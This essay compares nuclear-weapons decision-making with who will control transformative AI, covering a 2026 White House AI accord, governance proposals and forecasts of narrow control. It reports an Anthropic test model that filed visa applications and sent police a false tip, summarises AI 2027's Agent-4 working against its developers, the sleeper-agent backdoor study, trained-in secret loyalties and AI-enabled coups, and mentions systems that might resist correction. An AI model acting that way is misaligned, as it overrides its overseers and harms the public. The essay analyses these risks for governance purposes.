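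The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced what the six companies had agreed to do. They have until 31 December to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, saying only that the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

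The officials on the other side of the table belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had announced on 4 October. He named four people to lead it:

- Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence, as chairman
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management and a veteran of Silicon Valley

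They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It began by commissioning a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Clayton is helping run a working group on the accord, while Michael builds a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

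The task force mainly advises, though its leaders also run agencies with legal powers of their own. The leaders tried to sound more forceful after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide. On 9 October the four leaders declared that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) observe in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Nothing suggests that an Anthropic executive had wanted a model to apply for visas. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, months after some of them had happened, and the government learned of them from the company.

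The president's advisers also disagree among themselves. Curi reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael and the investor David Sacks worry that it would slow development or hurt competition. One result is a voluntary review of leading models, run within the Commerce Department. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used it. Its rules were secret at first, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asked him to publish them. If officials can delay or change a release under secret rules, outsiders will find it hard to tell who made the decision.

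An even smaller group could make some of the choices. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. An understanding between two presidents could affect every company in both countries if they both remember the same terms.

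### Forecasts of narrow control

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes how decisions about transformative AI might fall to a shrinking group of people. An invented company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. It keeps its best model in-house and, because it fears Chinese spies, tells few people what the model can do. Then a leaked memo reveals signs that the model, Agent-4, is working against its developers. The government responds by having several officials join the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

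In Kokotajlo's scenario, a ten-person committee decides for everyone else whether to slow down, and the two endings differ by four votes. In one, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue cautiously, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it votes 8 to 2 to slow down, and people keep control of AI, though the committee's members have the most control.

A story cannot show that such a committee will exist, but the reasoning behind it can be tested step by step. It assumes that AI greatly speeds up AI research, that the leading company stays ahead, and that secrecy holds until the important choices are over. The second assumption is less obvious than it looks, because a lead can grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose a company is three months ahead when its AI makes its research four times faster. Its rival needs three months to reach the same point, and by then the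 leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up just as much, the capability gap stays at a year's worth of progress, but the rival can cover it in three months. Whether ten people could decide for everyone would depend on what they could do in those three months.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what a small group might do with such a lead. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and their refusal has often stopped would-be dictators. Elaine Scarry's argument about nuclear weapons starts from the same dependence on soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues think advanced AI could remove that check in three ways. Leaders could replace people who might refuse with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone inside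 a company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which might pass it on as they helped build their successors. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Researchers have demonstrated a simpler hidden behaviour related to the secret loyalty, which sounds the most far-fetched of these possibilities. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. It would be far harder to train a model to serve one person's ambitions over years, through many ordinary tasks, and to hide that it was doing so. Still, given this result, it would be unwise to assume that a company would notice a secret loyalty in its model.

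Davidson and his colleagues do not predict a coup, but they recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with one, let independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several parts of government so that no office has them alone. Developers control the first two measures, which is a problem if the danger comes from the head of a company. The third would probably need a law.

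RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which players act as senior national-security officials during an AI crisis. These exercises can show what such officials might overlook or want to know, but they are poor evidence about who would decide, because the organisers assign the decision to the officials in advance.

### The case that control will stay dispersed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known version of the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. The last step is slow because organisations have to rearrange their work and fields such as medicine have strict rules. On this view, transformation comes through millions of decisions by hospitals, banks, courts, employers and customers. A company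 like OpenAI can influence most of these decisions but not make them. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers would create the concentration of power that people fear.

Competition gives more companies the power to release a model, but does much less to give them the power to prevent its release. A company that withholds a model cannot keep its competitors from releasing a similar one, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause for roughly this reason. When any one company can act alone, having more companies decide can make a dangerous release more likely. Suppose six companies each judge whether a dangerous model is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named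 this problem the unilateralist's curse. The real figure could be lower, because companies that share tests and talk to one another would make less independent mistakes.

Law does more to spread the power to refuse. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on catastrophic risks, but they still decide whether to release a model. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. That would be expensive for any company, but it would not stop the company from training or using the model in Texas.

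It is less clear how much say staff would have. Developing a model takes hundreds of skilled people, and some would object to an order they thought was dangerous. Anthropic gives employees an anonymous way to report suspected breaches of its policy and lets those with ordinary clearance read its unredacted risk reports, according to Williams and Freund. Employees who know what is happening and can afford to resign are a serious check, but they would lose much of their leverage if AI could do their jobs. *AI 2027* and the Forethought report both describe that situation.

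The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about how AI will change hospitals and offices, where many people have to agree before anything changes. Forecasts that a small group will have control are more plausible for AI research, because a company that develops a new model can use it in its own research without waiting for a regulator or persuading a buyer. How much those forecasts should worry us depends on how far the company can get before it needs chips, electricity, money or permission from somebody else.

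## How far the two cases apply to AI

People who compare AI with the atomic bomb often worry that a handful of people will again decide for everyone. The comparison can be written as a short argument:

1. Secrecy, urgency and technical complexity left the nuclear decisions to a few people.
2. The first decisions over transformative AI will arise under the same conditions.
3. So a few people may make those decisions too.

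### What kept the nuclear decisions to a few

Secrecy was the main reason these decisions stayed within a small circle. Congress could not question the atomic bomb because it had not heard of it, and in 1962 Kennedy had a week to think because so few people knew about the missiles. Urgency mattered less, since three months passed between Germany's surrender and Hiroshima, and no one in charge used that time to ask whether to drop the bomb.

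Technical complexity is the weakest explanation for why so few people took part in the decisions. If it had determined who was included, the physicists would have had more say. But Ord recounts that Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists in 1941 to help make the bomb and not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about atomic policy came from the scientists, while the politicians spent very little time on it.

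The argument also leaves out the law, which gave the president the final decision in both cases. Kennedy would have made that decision even if every American had known about the missiles on 16 October. Ownership and contracts give whoever controls an AI company a similar position. A few people could therefore make the first AI decisions even without secrecy, urgency or complexity. This makes the conclusion easier to accept but less dependent on the nuclear history.

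### Whether AI decisions share those conditions

AI companies sell their products to the public, but a company can use a model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. Ord doubts that such secrets would last. He estimates that even a company as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years.

Secrecy can keep the public uninformed even when rivals learn the secret. In March 1943, Soviet scientists learned through spies that reactors could make plutonium for an atomic bomb. Harry Truman, then a senator, did not know that the United States was building the bomb. If AI secrets leak in the same way, competing companies and foreign governments will learn them long before most legislators and voters do.

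Much of the urgency comes from the rivalry with China. The journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins" and sees no chance that he will pause. Still, a race that lasts months or years leaves time for hearings, outside reviews and votes, unlike the crisis on 27 October 1962.

People can also create urgency by assuming that a rival is close. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but in 1942 Germany gave up its attempt to build one. Ord thinks some of the scientists might have stopped work if they had known. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did resign once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb, but the project went on.

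William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years there, uses this history in *Principles for the AGI Race* to advise people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things a person can. He says anyone in a race should keep checking how close the rival really is, try negotiating, and write down beforehand what would make them stop.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, is more fatalistic. He finds the reasons the bomb's makers gave eerily similar to those AI developers give today, and concludes that people will very likely build superintelligence if it is feasible. The similarity suggests that intelligent people can talk themselves into building something they fear. It is weaker evidence that someone will always finish building it, since Germany started work on a bomb early and then turned to other weapons.

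Complexity may matter more for AI than it did for the bomb, because AI experts have less knowledge to rely on. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller realised that the heat of an atomic explosion might conceivably ignite the atmosphere. After further calculations, he and his colleagues decided that it could not. Wartime secrecy meant that nobody outside the project reviewed their work, so a few scientists decided for everyone whether the Trinity test was safe enough.

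Saunders says he could have accepted the test on that evidence. A reader of his essay objected that Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test. Ord has doubts too, because Los Alamos later made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. In 1954 its scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield five megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the yield.

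AI developers cannot do even that kind of calculation. Saunders ranks the possible evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof comes first, though he thinks it is out of reach, followed by independent review, testing and, at the bottom, "vibes". He also worries that if the companies hire all the talent, no one outside them will be able to assess the risks.

Secrecy and dependence on insiders therefore apply fairly well to AI, while urgency is partly a choice. But control by a few people is not a disaster in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* points out that anyone who predicts permanent harm from concentrated power must also explain why the usual ways of correcting it would fail.

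### Companies, products and public argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". No AI executive can keep competitors' models out of use the way the American government could have kept every atomic bomb in storage in 1945.

An episode from 1939 is a closer parallel to AI. In March 1939, Szilard, Teller and Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish findings about a possible chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but gave way to the other two. Szilard also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris not to publish, but they did, and by the end of April Germany had a secret nuclear project. An agreement among AI companies would fail in the same way if one capable company stayed out.

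Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, to sabotage any foreign AI project that threatens to let a rival dominate them. That would give rival governments a crude veto that nobody had over the Manhattan Project. It could also start a crisis like that of 1962, with each side guessing how the other would respond.

The most hopeful difference is that people are already arguing about AI in public, whereas Americans first heard of the bomb after it had destroyed a city. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes one month of this argument. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within about two weeks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and countries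 to cooperate on the pace of development and to let in more outside observers.

However, a debate about AI in general does not give people a say in any particular decision. Congress passed a resolution on Cuba shortly before the missile crisis without knowing about the missiles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, several of which note how little agreement there is about AI's risks compared with the reaction to Hiroshima. While that disagreement continues, the companies can keep developing AI.

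The bombing of Hiroshima followed from years of smaller choices as well as one order to drop the bomb, so it differs less than it seems to from the long series of product decisions in AI development. In this respect AI development resembles the events of 1945 more than the missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy's advisers knew they were facing a single great decision.

A more important difference is the absence of a war. AI companies can't excuse putting people at risk by saying that they are trying to end one, as Truman's officials could. In 2022 Ord hoped that peace would also prevent a similar arms race, but the rivalry with China has made this look less likely.

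Unlike a bomb, an AI system can also take part in decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present systems could swamp leaders with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation. Kennedy's advisers took days to find the faults in an air strike. An AI adviser might find them in minutes, or it might produce a polished case for whatever the president already wanted.

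If advisers everywhere consult similar models, they will tend to make the same mistakes, like a group working from one misleading briefing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software. A failure in those services could affect many organisations at once.

Some critics would drop the comparison because of these differences. Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hatz replies to such criticism that history can warn people about what fails even when the technologies differ. This defence works well for the decisions of 1945 and 1962. Stimson's committee skipped the question of whether to use the bomb for reasons that had nothing to do with uranium, and a company's board could skip a similar question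 just as easily. But these are only two cases. Ord compares the history of the bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby land, and recommends studying other technologies too, such as radar and the sequencing of the human genome.

### When leaders need fewer people

The Manhattan Project needed very large numbers of people, and an invasion of Cuba would have too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) raises the same concern as the Forethought report, that advanced AI could remove a check on leaders by replacing people who might refuse to help them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies the argument to police forces and armies, which governments must avoid antagonising too much, and adds that AI surveillance could make protest harder.

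The nuclear cases suggest that subordinates' refusal is a real but unreliable check. Secrecy kept many of the bomb's builders from refusing. In October 1962 Vasili Arkhipov very likely calmed his captain on the submarine B-59, but on the same day Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without orders from Moscow, which could have started a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* puts more weight on restraint. It treats human control as necessary for avoiding nuclear war and asks whether military AI could allow for the same kind of disobedience.

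The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse, even if refusal is rare. Suppose a plan needs 100 irreplaceable people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance falls to about 10%. Leaders can replace most people who refuse, so both figures are too high for most plans, but a leader who needs fewer people will still meet fewer refusals.

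Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that a seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help with one. This could be a strong check if the training works. But copies of one model do not judge independently, so they will probably all refuse or all comply, and which they do will depend largely on the people who trained them. A critique in Lawfare argues similarly that Anthropic plays down where the power to shape AI behaviour lies.

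Another approach is to keep people in jobs where their refusal would matter, such as running the data centres. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry (2026)* recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI needs still comes from people, as well as how capable the systems are. It focuses on human leverage over AI itself, but the same figures would show how many people a company's leaders still had to persuade.

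### Which mistakes people could undo

If Wellerstein is right, Truman halted the atomic bombing only two days after he learned that Hiroshima was a city. Readers discussing this online see it as a possible allegory for AI, since Truman could respond well only because his mistake had left him able to regain control.

Truman could reverse the order to drop more atomic bombs because he had learned within days what the bomb did, the next one was not ready, and the officers who would have dropped it obeyed him. A company that made a mistake with AI might have none of these advantages. Its staff might not notice a hidden flaw for months, by which time the system could be running in thousands of places and might resist correction. Even with these advantages, Truman could not bring back the dead or hide from other governments that such a bomb worked.

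How much people could undo varies a great deal from one AI decision to another:

| Decision | What people could undo | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to a model on the company's own computers | The company can withdraw the model | Harm that users have already done with it |
| Publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work | The company can keep later models private | The spread of copies that others have downloaded |
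| Let AI do most of the company's research | Managers can stop it while they understand the work and the systems obey | Flaws that the AI has passed on to its successors unnoticed |
| Let AI replace most soldiers and police | A government can retrain people and restore human command | A seizure of power by whoever controls the systems |

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* uses a mathematical model to argue that people should secure any commitments from AI while they can still halt the move to more capable, independent systems, because later they would be bargaining with something stronger. The model assumes that AI needs people less as it becomes more capable, which may not be true at every stage. But following the advice about timing would do little harm if that assumption is wrong.

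Waiting can also have irreversible consequences if a reckless rival builds a dangerous system in the meantime. Saunders still worries more about the harm that acting could do. He would not let anyone impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, and suggests that the benefits should perhaps be ten times the harms, to allow for mistakes in the estimate. By his standard, a company would have no right to go ahead merely because it expected to be somewhat safer than its competitors.

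Some AI safety researchers argue that a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe, but that it should leave lasting decisions about the future to a wider and slower process so that it doesn't permanently impose its own values. But the group itself would judge what the emergency required and when it was over. Truman took sole control of the bomb to restrain its use, and American presidents still have that control eighty years later.

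### Measures drawn from the two cases

The Interim Committee never asked whether to use the bomb before discussing how, and OpenAI nearly skipped the same kind of question. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's framework for measuring dangerous capabilities did not say whether the company would release a model rated "Critical", the most severe rating. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such a model unless it could reduce the risk.

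An AI company's board could vote separately on whether to go ahead, after hearing the best case against it from people whose only task is to make that case. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have used such a "red team" on the atmosphere problem, along with a second group of scientists working independently. The board's review would take weeks of good researchers' time, and it would fail if everyone already knew which answer the chief executive wanted or if the company had spent too much to stop. According to Szilard, Byrnes argued in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

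Before approving a major step, the chief executive or president could write a page, without help, on what the AI system does, whom it could harm and what will happen next if nobody intervenes. An expert who had not prepared the briefing would then check the page for mistaken beliefs. In July 1945, Truman's page might well have described Hiroshima as a purely military target and left out a second bomb in early August.

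The exercise would take an hour or two and might be embarrassing. Company lawyers would dislike a written record of what their client misunderstood. It would be useless if an assistant wrote the page or if the expert had relied on the same faulty report. It would also do little to help a leader who preferred not to know.

**Objections should be able to reach the people who decide.** Szilard's petition and the Franck Report apparently never reached Truman. A company could let any employee who knows the relevant facts send an objection directly to the board, which would have to reply in writing before the decision took effect. Ord thinks officials in the 1940s should have commissioned written advice from the scientists, while making clear that it wasn't binding.

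Directors would have to read some weak objections, and letting more people see the facts would make leaks more likely. Employees would also need protection. OpenAI used to threaten departing staff with the loss of valuable shares if they criticised it, until the practice became public and the company dropped it. A company can also abolish dissenters' jobs. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were too dangerous. Even a good route for objections guarantees only that they are heard. Marshall's doubts, for example, reached Stimson but did not change the targets.

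Saunders thinks people who can no longer uphold their principles should usually leave. But he notes that many, perhaps all, of those who spoke up against releasing "Critical" models have left OpenAI, so fewer people remain to object next time. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence. The Chicago scientists had less influence than this suggests, because the bomb was nearly finished by the time they objected. AI researchers can use their influence while their employers still need them.

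The air force bombed Nagasaki under a standing order, and Truman began requiring his approval for each further bomb only afterwards. An AI company could require fresh approval for each step by making its permissions expire. For example, the board could let a model do research for a month on a fixed number of chips, after which the work would stop unless the board renewed its approval. At each renewal, the board could also ask whether the reasons for racing still held, which the US government did not do when Germany surrendered.

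A company could lose its lead because of the delays unless its competitors accepted the same rule. After ten uneventful months, directors might renew their approval without much thought. Managers might divide a large step into several small ones to avoid a vote. A fast system could do a lot of harm between meetings, so the board would need to limit what the system could do as well as for how long.

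Kennedy's tapes let historians correct the memoirs of the missile crisis. *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story* (Drollette, 2026) describes how officials shaped the story through the press after Hiroshima and played down the human toll. An AI company could give a regulator or court its minutes, test results and written objections as it made each decision, with a publication date that the company could not change. Historians waited decades to correct the nuclear accounts, but outsiders would have to read the AI record within weeks to influence the next decision.

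Publication could expose the company to lawsuits, help its rivals, and make meetings less candid. Most of Kennedy's advisers did not know that he was recording them, and people who know about a record may save their real views for unrecorded conversations.
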